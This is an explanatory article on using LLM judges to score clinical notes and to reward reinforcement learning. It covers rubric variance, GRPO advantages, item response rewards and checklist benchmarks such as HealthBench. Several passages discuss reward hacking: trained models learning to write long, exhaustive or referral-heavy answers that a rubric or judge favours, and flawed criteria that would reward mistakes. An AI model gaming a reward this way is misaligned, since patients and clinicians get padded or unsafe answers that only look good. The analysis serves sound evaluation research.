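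The leftover variation is what remains in each figure after subtracting its note's average and its wording's average and adding back the overall average of 3.75. Eight of these differences are 0.1 in size and four are 0. Their squares add up to 0.08, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a variance of 0.0133. Each figure averages two scores, so half the repeat variance, 0.01, is part of this. The rest comes from wordings that affect some notes more than others.

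| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.3367 − 0.0133 / 3 | 0.3322 | 85% |
| Wording, same effect on every note | 0.0400 − 0.0133 / 4 | 0.0367 | 9% |
| Wording, different effects on different notes | 0.0133 − 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 1% |
| Repeat | 0.2² / 2 | 0.0200 | 5% |

The wording of the rubric can change which system scores higher, even though 85% of the variance is due to the text. System X leads by 0.3 with wording 1 and by 0.1 with wording 2, but trails by 0.1 with wording 3. This reversal comes from the smallest part of the variance, because wording 3 favours system Y's notes. System X's average lead is 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.12 (the standard deviation of the three gaps, 0.2, divided by √3), so we can't tell from this audit which system is better.

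The 9% affects fixed cutoffs but not the ranking, because a more generous wording raises every score together, as a lenient judge does. A rule to review every note below 3.4 would select two notes under wording 1 and none under wording 3.

A real audit needs many more visits, since two could favour one system by chance. A wording can also favour one system's style, and only averaging over more wordings reduces that bias. If the gap between systems kept a standard deviation of 0.2 across wordings, reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 16 wordings. It may be more practical to average over five and treat systems with a small gap as tied.

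It is also reasonable to choose the wording whose scores agree best with clinicians' ratings, provided the team tests it on notes that weren't used to choose it. The audit should include one version with a deliberately different standard, such as a stricter definition of completeness. If the scores barely change with that version either, the judge may not be applying the rubric.

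## What happens when the score becomes a training reward?

When scores are used only to rank systems, random errors on single notes partly cancel out over hundreds of notes. In reinforcement learning, every score changes the model a little, and the training method can turn a tiny difference between two notes' scores into a large one. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers from the same model to the same prompt.

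### From scores to advantages

For visit notes, one round of GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes several notes from the same conversation, often eight. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. The jury scores each note, and the score is the reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the note's advantage.
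4. Training makes notes with a positive advantage more likely and notes with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) write the third step as:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

R_i is the reward of note i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four notes score 2, 3, 4 and 5, their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

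The fourth step adjusts the probability of each token in each note. If the advantage is positive, the training objective improves as the token becomes more likely, but only until its probability is 20% higher than when the model wrote the note. If the advantage is negative, the same 20% limit applies to lowering its probability. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a fixed earlier version of itself.

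Every token in a note gets the same advantage. If one wrong dose gives a 500-word note a low score, training makes the correct sentences less likely along with the wrong one. The model can learn which part lowered the score only over many notes, because wrong doses appear more often in notes with low scores.

The advantages are also relative to the group, so if all eight notes contain the same dangerous dose, the one with the neatest headings may still get a positive advantage.

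### Which judge errors cancel out

Adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. A judge that overrates every note by the same amount is therefore harmless here. So is a judge that compresses the scale evenly, for example by giving 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 to notes that deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. Converting the scores with (x − 1)/4 also gives the same advantages as converting them with x/5.

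For the same reason, correcting a severe jury by adding a constant to its scores has no effect on training. A judge that gives its own company's model higher scores also does no harm if it raises the scores of all that model's notes equally, because every note in the group comes from that model. But a judge that gives longer notes higher scores will still push the model to write longer notes.

Squeezing does matter when the judge can only give whole numbers. The three judges in the earlier example of severity, central tendency and a ceiling would produce these advantages if the four notes came from the same visit:

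| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (2, 3, 4, 5) | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Severe judge (1, 2, 3, 4) | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Judge with central tendency (3, 3, 4, 4) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judge at the ceiling (4, 5, 5, 5) | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Training on the severe judge's scores has exactly the same effect as training on the clinicians' ratings. Training on the scores of the judge at the ceiling makes the model more likely to write note B, which the clinicians rated below the group's average, and rewards the best note no more than note B.

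### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight notes score 4, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from them. With a jury of three, that wastes 24 judge calls.

Ties are common on a dimension where most notes get the top rating. If 89% of notes get a 5 for clarity, as GPT-4o's ratings in MedHELM suggest, and the ratings are independent, then all eight notes would get a 5 in 39% of groups (0.89⁸). The true share would probably be higher, because eight notes by one model about one visit tend to be more alike than texts by nine different models.

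A composite score or a long checklist has fewer ties than a single rating because it combines several judgments. In the medical training data that Yazdani and colleagues used, only 5.8% of pairs of answers in a group of eight had the same total, compared with 20.6% on science questions. Single criteria are far less informative, since between 52% and 81% of them, across their datasets and models, got the same verdict for every answer in the group.

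*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates each criterion on a coarse scale from 0 to 2, and a program halves the rating. The prompt doesn't define a 1. Eight answers would often tie if they were rated on a single criterion, but the reward combines several.

Some of those criteria change during training. A second model reads the eight answers and writes new criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones. The program then drops any of these newer criteria on which all the answers scored the same, and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviations. This keeps the answers from all getting the same reward, but a large standard deviation can also come from a judge that scores erratically. Dropping criteria is also risky in medicine.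 If every answer currently mentions a drug allergy, a criterion about allergies could be dropped, even though it would be needed if the model later stopped mentioning them. *DR Tulu* reduces this risk by keeping an initial set of criteria throughout training.

Reinforcement learning with these ratings, plus rewards for searching, citations and correct formatting, raised the model's HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. This shows that coarse ratings can support useful training, but not that a scale from 0 to 2 is best, because Shao and colleagues left other scales to future work.

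### Small differences become large ones

Suppose one note in a group of n scores higher than the rest, which all tie. If the gap is d, the best note is d(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other gives:

A = √(n − 1)

The gap has disappeared from the formula. In a group of eight, the best note's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get 2.47 for the best note.)

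This example compares two groups of eight notes, with scores calculated by MedHELM's rule and converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first group, seven notes contain a dangerous dose, and all three judges give each of them 2 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 5 for clarity. The eighth has the right dose and gets 5 for everything. In the second group, all eight notes are equally good, but one judge gives one of them an extra point for clarity.

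| | Gap in score | Advantage of the best note | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One note has the right dose | 0.250 | 2.65 | 0.219 |
| One note gets an extra point for clarity | 0.028 | 2.65 | 0.024 |

The extra point adds only 1/36 on this scale, but it has as strong an effect on training as the corrected dose. ε is usually around 0.0001, which is too small to reduce this effect much.

A missing judge reply can have the same effect. Losing the strictest judge's ratings raises a note's average slightly, and in a group of otherwise tied notes, that note would get an advantage of 2.65. Repeating the failed call or leaving that judge out for the whole group would be safer.

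Judge noise may also matter more as training goes on. Suppose the jury's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the true quality of notes for one visit initially has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. True quality then accounts for 90% of the variance in the rewards. If the model's notes later become more consistent, and the standard deviation of their true quality falls to 0.05 points, that share drops to 20%. The advantages are as large as before, but they now mostly reflect noise.

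One very low score has the opposite effect on the notes around it. Suppose five notes in a group score 4 and three score 4.5. The notes with a 4 get an advantage of −0.77, and those with a 4.5 get 1.29. If one of the notes with a 4 instead fails a safety gate and scores 1, its advantage is −2.59, while the remaining 4s rise to 0.17 and the 4.5s fall to 0.63. Training now makes the four remaining notes with a 4 more likely, although they haven't changed. That seems acceptable when the failed note really is dangerous, but a false alarm from the gate would distort the training signal from all eight notes.

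### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Leave-one-out methods, which compare each answer with the average of the others, don't divide either. Without that division, the corrected dose counts nine times as much as the extra point for clarity (last column of the table).

Without the division, uniform leniency still cancels out, but the effect of scoring within a narrower range does not. If a judge uses the whole scale for visit notes and only 4 and 5 for discharge summaries, the summaries will have less influence on training, even if they really differ from one another as much as the notes do. The choice depends partly on which problem is worse. Dropping the division looks safer for a jury whose scores often differ by a ninth of a point for no good reason.

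As a compromise, a team could keep the division but use a much larger ε. With ε = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, the note with the right dose gets an advantage of 1.20, and the note with the extra point for clarity gets 0.22. The team could choose ε by scoring the same notes several times and measuring how much the scores vary.

None of these changes makes a noisy score more accurate. They only limit how far it can move the model.

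### Item response rewards

If the reward is the sum of the points for each criterion, two answers with the same total get the same reward, even if they met different criteria. Yazdani and colleagues instead use item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where a hard exam question and an easy one provide different information about a student.

Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The chance that an answer of quality z meets the criterion is:

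P = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. The reward is the value of z that best fits both the answer's full set of verdicts and a starting assumption that quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Here is an invented example with three criteria of equal difficulty (b = 0):

- The note names the left knee (a = 1).
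- The note says how often the knee gives way (a = 2).
- The note records the patient's penicillin allergy (a = 0.5).

| Criteria met | Share of criteria met | Estimated quality | Advantage from the share | Advantage from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Knee and frequency | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Knee and allergy | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.74 |
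| Knee only | 0.33 | −0.29 | −1.41 | −1.18 |

The two notes in the middle have the same number of points, but their estimates are far apart. Difficulty can also separate tied notes, because meeting a hard criterion raises the estimate more than meeting an easy one, and failing a hard criterion lowers it less.

A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. After each training step, the program estimates the quality of the current answers and adjusts the network so that its predictions better fit the verdicts on those answers. The values of a and b can therefore change as the model improves.

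The main clinical objection is that a vital criterion can count for little, because the formula doesn't use the points that the rubric's author assigned to each criterion. In the example, the allergy can be important and still have low discrimination, which means only that otherwise good notes miss it nearly as often as poor ones do.

The method also assumes all the criteria measure one shared quality. But a note can be thorough but too long, or well organized but unsafe. Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. They suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

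### Does it train a better model?

Yazdani and colleagues trained three models on medical questions, two sets of science questions and a mixed collection. GPT-5.5 judged every criterion separately. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the trained models' answers met on new prompts, averaged over the four datasets:

| Model | GRPO with rubric points | GRPO with item response rewards |
|---|---|---|
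| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7 | 53.8 |

The 1.7-point gain appeared only with the first model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the published intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs, so some of the gain could be luck. A simpler method, POW3R, starts with the rubric's points and adjusts them based on how much the current answers differ on each criterion. It achieved 0.9 of the 1.7 points.

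Some evidence counts against the worry about ignored points. When the team scored Qwen3.5-4B's answers with the rubric's own points, item response rewards were again 1.7 points ahead. On HealthBench, after training on the medical questions, the same model met 60.9% of the criteria with item response rewards and 59.8% with ordinary GRPO. But these are averages, which could mask a small loss on a few safety criteria. They also count criteria that a judge model marked as met, so they don't show which answers clinicians would prefer.

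The other benefit is that the program can make fewer judge requests by judging only the criteria that should reveal most about the current answers. These are mostly criteria with high discrimination that an answer has about an even chance of meeting. Judging half of the criteria cut the number of judge requests by 49%, from 7,685 to 3,916 per training step on the medical data, and made each step 24% to 29% faster.

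Judging fewer criteria saves work but reduces the gain. With half of the criteria judged, the model scored about the same as with ordinary GRPO and full judging. With 80% judged, it scored 0.9 points higher. A clinical team would want to judge the safety criteria every time, even when the answers nearly always meet them.

The type of judge error also matters. The team deliberately flipped some verdicts and measured how close the resulting advantages stayed to the originals. When the errors affected only 30% of the criteria, a version of the item response method stayed closer than a plain count of criteria met. When the judge was too lenient with longer answers, the plain count did better in all 19 comparisons. This is a concern for long clinical texts, because a judge that favours length makes the same error on many criteria at once, and the item response method can count that shared error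 as quality.

### Reward gain imbalance

A criterion can also gain influence because it is easy for the judge to check. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that answer "Yes" or "No" for each criterion. The score is the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No". It is about 2.9 if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 95%, and 0.4 at 60%.

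The reward gain of a criterion is the average score of answers that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the reward is a plain average, a criterion with twice the gain has twice the influence. Any explicit weight is multiplied by the gain as well. Take two invented notes:

| Criterion | Note X | Note Y | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the usual headings | −2 (not met) | 7 (met) | 9 |
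| Omits nothing whose absence could cause harm | 2 (met) | −2 (not met) | 4 |
| Has a plan that suits the patient's problem | 2 (met) | −2 (not met) | 4 |
| **Average score** | **0.67** | **1.00** | |

Note X meets two criteria and note Y only one, but note Y gets the higher reward because the judge has very high confidence about the headings. This could plausibly happen with clinical text, since the judges tested by DeLucia and colleagues were poor at recognizing dangerous omissions.

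Fan and colleagues split the difference between two rewards into three parts. For note X minus note Y, they are:

- **The base signal (+1.89)** is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain, 5.67. Note X meets one more criterion than note Y, and 5.67 / 3 = 1.89.
- **The imbalance (−2.22)** comes from unequal gains. It is negative here because note Y meets the criterion with the largest gain.
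- **The residual (0)** is whatever the average scores don't explain, such as a judge's unusual doubt about one note.

The total is −0.33, so the imbalance reverses the order. The imbalance can also help when the better note happens to meet the criteria with large gains. With Mistral-7B as the judge, on a collection in which every criterion has a correct verdict, raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance helped and 86.4% when it hurt.

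### Equalize the gains or limit them?

The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to correct the problem by rescaling each criterion so that answers that met it averaged 1 and the others averaged 0. They did the rescaling with the correct verdicts, which a real training run wouldn't have. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 79.1% for Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge.

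They explain that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Standardizing the three Likert dimensions has the same problem. They also left a criterion's scores unchanged if all the answers in a group met it or none did, which may have added to the damage. Raw scores can differ by many points, while the rescaled ones differ by about 1, so noise in the unchanged criteria could outweigh real differences in the others. Rankings based on probabilities, which already lie between 0 and 1, fell less, by 2.9 and 2.6 points. That fits this explanation, but since those rankings still fell, the unchanged scores don't account for the whole decline.

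Their own method limits extreme scores instead. It pools all the scores in a group, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and reduces any score above the upper median to that one. For notes X and Y, the medians are −2 and 2. Note Y's 7 becomes a 2, which lowers its average to −0.67, below note X's average.

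This has the opposite effect to item response rewards, which give more influence to criteria that separate answers sharply. But discrimination depends on how well a verdict correlates with an answer's other verdicts, while reward gain depends on how confidently the judge gives that verdict. Neither measures how much a criterion matters to a patient, and Fan and colleagues count an answer as better simply because it meets more criteria.

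Limiting the scores improved rankings only slightly in most tests. The share of groups in the right order rose from 75.3% to 77.2% for Mistral-7B and from 84.9% to 85.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. On a second collection with six answers per prompt, Qwen3.6-27B improved more, from 37.0% to 42.1%. But on a separate test set from the first collection, its share fell slightly, from 81.6% to 81.0%.

The effect on training was much larger. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on general writing tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three runs per method. On WritingBench, a test scored from 10 to 100 by a different model, the averages were:

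| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Raw scores | 45.8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 48.5 |
| Limited scores | 52.2 |

The three runs of each method differed from one another by much less than these gaps. The effect may be large because GRPO uses the size of each score difference as well as the order. A single extreme score increases the group's standard deviation and shrinks the advantages of all the other answers, even when the ranking is right.

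It is uncertain how much of this applies to a jury's Likert ratings. A rating from 1 to 5 can't be as extreme as a raw score, so there may be less to gain from limiting it. Fan and colleagues also didn't train a model on a count of the criteria met. Such a count also limits every score, and it doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities.

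## Do yes-or-no checklists work better than Likert ratings?

A checklist replaces a broad question, such as how complete an answer is, with many narrow yes-or-no questions. Most medical checklists also use criteria written for one particular question, whereas the same three Likert ratings apply to every text. If a checklist does better, either difference could be the reason.

### How HealthBench works

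Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025, a set of 5,000 health conversations in which the tested model writes the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it, and that the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

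Each criterion carries points, positive for content the physicians wanted in the answer and negative for content they wanted kept out. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met. A program then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the total of all the positive points.

A checklist can be used to grade three answers to the patient who asked, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The criteria and points here are invented. Answer A, from the earlier discussion of completeness, says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests paracetamol. Answer B says that ibuprofen is safe with any blood pressure tablet, but that paracetamol is another option. Answer C fills a page and covers everything on the checklist.

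| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Met | – | Met |
| Warns of kidney damage with some blood pressure tablets | 7 | – | – | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol or another alternative | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Asks which tablets the patient takes | 5 | – | – | Met |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe with any blood pressure tablet | −10 | – | Met | – |
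| **Score (points / 20)** | | **0.40** | **−0.35** | **1.00** |

Scores below zero also occur in practice. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) contains two notes about a child with an ear infection. One included examination findings that nobody had reported and scored −0.25, while the other kept to the facts supplied and scored 0.82.

Checklists can still cover the qualities that Likert rubrics rate. HealthBench groups its criteria under accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following, so it can also report a score for each.

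### Does the grader agree with physicians?

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's verdicts against 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a program that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

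However, OpenAI's check covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In a sample that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may do better on these, since a criterion like "warns of kidney damage" is easy to look for, but OpenAI's check didn't include them.

Physicians also disagree when they grade with yes-or-no criteria. They split on 22.5% of the cases in the HealthBench check. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese edition, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51). Their scores for whole cases differed by 0.235 on average, which is more than the gap between most competing models' scores.

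Leniency distorts many Likert ratings, but Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in yes-or-no verdicts to differences in how readily physicians marked a criterion as met. They also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can therefore reduce some of the disagreement by giving physicians more information.

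### Newer editions and scores

*HealthBench Professional*, from 2026, has 525 conversations with clinicians and 1,135 criteria, only about two per conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September 2026, gives these scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
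| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4. Bias towards the grader's own model family could account for a gap of two or three points. To guard against this, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second grader whenever the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one point above another and doesn't tie its criteria to medical evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper on treatment outcomes, checked the Professional edition's 985 clinical criteria against clinical guidelines and found support for 881 (89%) and a contradiction for 28. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. The result answers the objection about evidence fairly well but doesn't address how the points are ranked.

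### Do checklists favour long, cautious answers?

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* objects that HealthBench's criteria "reward exhaustive, risk-averse responses". It argues that such responses may suit a chatbot that advises patients by itself, but that clinicians want an assistant that answers briefly and takes follow-up questions. It also says that HealthBench leaves out structured work such as writing notes.

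The scoring rule makes the objection plausible. Answer C gets full marks at one page and would still get them at three, because no criterion in the example penalizes length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as rewarding the presence of something and 22.5% as rewarding its absence, so an answer that says more has more chances to gain points than to lose them.

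OpenAI partly addresses the concern about length by adjusting the Professional scores for it. Yang and colleagues address it more directly. They trained a model on HealthBench conversations about health data, using the physicians' criteria as the reward, and its average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 425. Many of these tasks ask for a reformatted note or a summary, where extra material is usually a fault, so answers to patients' questions might still get longer. These tasks also weaken the complaint about structured work, though they make up only 477 of the 5,000 conversations.

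Adjusting for length doesn't correct for caution, because a short answer can still earn points for telling everyone to see a doctor. *Does the Citation Matter?* drops the criteria about seeking care in one analysis, and rescoring HealthBench's models the same way would show how much of their lead depends on referrals. The MedHELM article gives no measurements to support its objection, and it concedes that criteria written for single questions might work better than its own general ones, particularly for subjective tasks.

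### Rubrics as Rewards

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI training study by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question and using GPT-4o mini as the judge. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a checklist, with 7.5 criteria on average, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

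The team turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In **explicit aggregation**, the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion and a program combines them:

r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

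In **implicit aggregation**, the judge does the combining:

r = f(x, y, {d_1, …, d_k})

The judge f reads the question x, the answer y and the labelled criteria d_1 to d_k, then gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10. A program converts this rating to a score from 0 to 1.

One training question shows how much the choice can matter. It is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq.

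Suppose one answer recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning. Another recommends giving only about 150 mEq because rapid full correction could cause harm.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Full dose | Short and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 1.0 | Met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | – | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | – | Met |
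| Shows the calculation before the reduced dose | 0.7 | Arguable | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | – |
| Says what the base deficit means | 0.3 | Met | – |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | – | Met |
| **Explicit reward** | | **0.38 or 0.51** | **0.49** |

If the judge accepts the calculation in the first answer, the answer with a dose five times too high scores slightly higher than the safe one. Any weighted mean has this weakness, even when the rating is split into yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that gives one overall rating can treat the dose as decisive, but it isn't required to.

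Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns credit, as in the last row of the table. But the printed criterion begins "Does not mention the risks", and they instructed GPT-4o to use that kind of wording. If criteria like this were used in training with a weight of +0.9, training would have rewarded the mistakes they describe.

### What the scores show

To compare rewards, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria:

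| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without a reward | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |

A model trained with good criteria did 12 points better than one trained with a plain rating. In the last three rows, which all used implicit aggregation, the judge gave one rating from 1 to 10 and only the information in its prompt changed. The difference therefore doesn't show that checklists work better than Likert ratings.

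The team also tried a fixed checklist of four general criteria, such as "The response is concise and to the point", with a yes-or-no verdict on each. It did poorly. Putting the methods side by side separates the two differences between checklists and Likert rubrics:

| | General standard | Criteria for the particular question |
|---|---|---|
| **One rating from 1 to 10** | Poor | Best overall |
| **Yes-or-no verdicts** | Poor | Good, slightly behind |

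So the gain seems to come from criteria that fit the question, and the yes-or-no form adds little or nothing. A reference answer provides similar information. Showing one to the judge without any checklist gained 7.8 of the 12 points, as much as using criteria that a model wrote without a reference.

Small gaps in these results mean little, because what appears to be the same set-up, o3-mini's criteria based on reference answers, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. The 1.1-point lead over physicians' criteria could therefore be luck, and it isn't evidence that a model writes better criteria than a physician. The labels didn't help, since the score was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them, but that gap is too small to show that they did harm. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference (37.2%), while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

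Importance labels may still matter in other set-ups. A judge that gives a single rating can weight the dose more heavily than the layout even without labels, but a program that adds up verdicts needs them to do so.

The quality of the model that writes the criteria made only a small difference. Without reference answers, criteria written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and criteria written by a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. The small model's criteria still worked much better than a plain rating.

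There are good reasons to doubt that the 12-point gap would hold elsewhere. The plain rating is a weak baseline because the judge rates only "overall quality", on a scale with only its ends defined, and the prompt doesn't mention accuracy or completeness. GPT-4o mini also graded both the training and the test answers, so a model that learned to write answers that this judge rates highly would score well on both. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the judge on their own medical questions, the gain from using criteria was 2.6 points with GPT-4o mini, 4.7 with a small Qwen judge and only 0.1 with a middle-sized one.

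In a separate test that involved no training, the team took about 3,000 answers that physicians had approved, had o3 make each one worse, and asked judges to rate both versions from 1 to 10. Judges of every size rated the original higher more often when they were given criteria for the question, and the smallest improved most. But a checklist isn't enough by itself, since the judges that DeLucia and colleagues tested on MedExpert wrote their own checklists and still did no better than guessing.

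### Newer models

Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini both date from 2024. The closest newer clinical study is by Yang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and used GPT-4.1 to grade the results against physicians' criteria. They compared general criteria with specific ones, but all of their rewards used yes-or-no criteria, so the study can't show whether these work better than Likert ratings.

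Health-SCORE, their method, lies between the two. They grouped the physicians' criteria for health data tasks by meaning and condensed them into 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing clinical information. For each conversation, a model then picks the relevant ones, 11.5 on average. Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Criteria | Score |
|---|---|
| One general criterion (follow the user's instructions) | 0.278 |
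| Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each conversation | 0.321 |
| Relevant criteria from the list of 29 | 0.345 |
| All 29 criteria every time | 0.051 |

The last row shows how badly a fixed checklist can perform. One of its 29 criteria requires combination therapy and another requires the standard headings of a visit note, neither of which makes sense for most questions. The reusable list did about as well as the physicians' own criteria, so criteria seem to work when they apply to the question, even if they weren't written specifically for it.

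Two features of the study probably inflate Health-SCORE's results. The model's prompt included the selected criteria, in addition to the training rewards for meeting them, and prompts like these raised scores even for models without the extra training. The list of criteria also seems to draw on the test conversations. The team describes 500 checked assignments as 10% of the total, which implies about 5,000 criteria, roughly what all 477 conversations would supply. But Health-SCORE also came first on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different criteria, so this overlap can't fully explain its results.

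Other recent work doesn't settle the question. Yazdani and colleagues trained newer models on medical checklists, but they compared ways of combining criteria, not checklists with Likert ratings. A good replication would give a current judge the same criteria twice, once for separate verdicts and once for a single rating. It would also repeat each training run, because a gap of one or two points isn't reliable from a single run. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains Qwen3 models on HealthBench, averages its results over five runs.

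### What each method costs

The number of judge calls depends mainly on whether each criterion gets its own call:

| Method | Calls per answer | Calls for 16 answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 10, with or without criteria | 1 | 16 |
| MedHELM's jury, three ratings in each reply | 3 | 48 |
| Explicit aggregation with 7.5 criteria | 7.5 | 120 |
| HealthBench with 11 criteria | 11 | 176 |

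*Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 requests to grade 3,474 AI Overviews, and each request repeated the question and the overview. The extra calls don't reliably improve the verdicts. In RAND's comparison, separate calls helped some small judges but made GPT-4.1 slightly worse. Unlike a single rating, though, separate verdicts show which criterion an answer lost points on.

Writing the criteria can take far longer than applying them. Yang and colleagues note that HealthBench took its 262 physicians 11 months, while two experts needed several weeks to check the 29-item list. A model can write a checklist in seconds, but a good one seems to require a reference answer, which someone also has to produce.

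For visit notes, the same checklist can be used to grade every system's note about a visit. Writing one checklist per visit is practical for a benchmark of 120 visits, but not for checking the notes that a clinic produces each day, because nobody has written criteria for those visits. General ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity need no preparation, which is probably their greatest advantage.

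### Faults that no criterion covers

A checklist can only penalize problems its author thought of. If answer C also told the patient to take 10 grams of paracetamol a day, a dangerous overdose, it would still score 1.00, because none of the five criteria mentions the dose. A judge asked for a general accuracy rating would at least have a reason to check the dose.

Such gaps may be common. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for flaws in *HealthBench Professional*. By majority vote, 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the user's message called for, and 56% of the criteria were too rigid or tested the wrong thing. These figures are rough because the five models agreed poorly about which criteria were flawed (kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw). Still, gaps are hard to avoid with only two criteria per conversation.

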